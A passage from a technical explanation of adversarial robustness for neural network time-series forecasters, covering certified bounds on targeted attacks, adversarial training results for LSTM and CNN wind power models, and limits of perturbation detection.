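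Kumar and colleagues state the result for accuracy, but their proof requires only that the score at each step lie between 0 and 1. The result therefore also applies to a score that is 1 when the output matches a target fixed in advance and 0 otherwise. The average of that score is TASR, so in the example with w = 2 an attack could raise the expected TASR from 0.5 to at most 0.7. For a regressor whose outputs and targets lie between 0 and 1, the same formula limits how far an attack can reduce TMSE.

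The guarantee would cover an LSTM that resets its state for each window, though the paper tested only convolutional networks. It doesn't cover a recurrent network that carries its state through the whole stream, because that network's outputs can depend on more than the last w items. Earlier guarantees for models that use the entire past weakened as the stream grew, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this may be unavoidable.

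### Adversarial training

The most common practical defence comes without a proof. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Heinrich and colleagues did this with their wind power models, using only perturbed examples and generating new ones at every training step. These are the results, with errors as a percentage of installed capacity:

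| | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarial | CNN, ordinary | CNN, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Error under untargeted PGD | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| TARS, four target shapes | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |
| TARS, four target ranges | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |

The training helped the LSTM little, raising its TARS for the constant target from 0.86 to 0.90. The LSTM's error fell by 0.31 points under an untargeted attack but rose by 0.34 points without one, so the training would reduce its overall error only if attackers altered more than about half of all forecasts. For the CNN, the threshold is about one forecast in forty.

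The CNN was trained only on untargeted attacks, but this also protected it against targeted ones. This may be because training made the network less sensitive to small input changes in general, so an attacker could move the forecast less in any direction. After training, the CNN's average DRS ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 across the four target shapes, which suggests that the attacks removed only about 10 to 14 per cent of the distance to the target. Protection was weakest when the target was between 0.25 and 0.5 of capacity, and attackers could still steer some individual forecasts to their targets.

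Heinrich and colleagues tested the models with the same algorithm, bound and number of steps as in training. They chose a number of steps that could be doubled without improving the attack, so the attack was not weakened by having too few. A different kind of attack could still be stronger, like the one that defeated PGD-trained text classifiers in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. The improved scores are therefore an upper limit on the models' robustness, and a lower limit would require a certificate.

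### Detecting the perturbation

A defender can also try to detect and discard altered inputs, for instance by looking for the high-frequency traces that Govindarajulu and colleagues noticed. But an attacker who knows about the check can avoid it. In the three-step network, the best perturbation for a target of 2 raises every input by 0.1, so it adds no jumps. Feng and colleagues' frequency loss would help an attacker find similarly smooth perturbations for larger networks.

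Govindarajulu and colleagues' statistical test compares forecast errors, so an operator could run it only after the true values arrive. By then, the false forecast may already have influenced a trade or a power plant's schedule.

Detection and certification could support each other. If a detector reliably rejects every input that jumps by more than a certain amount, a proof needs to cover only the remaining perturbations, which may tighten its bounds. A detector that has caught all the attacks tried so far doesn't justify narrowing the proof in this way, because its success depends on how strong those attacks were.
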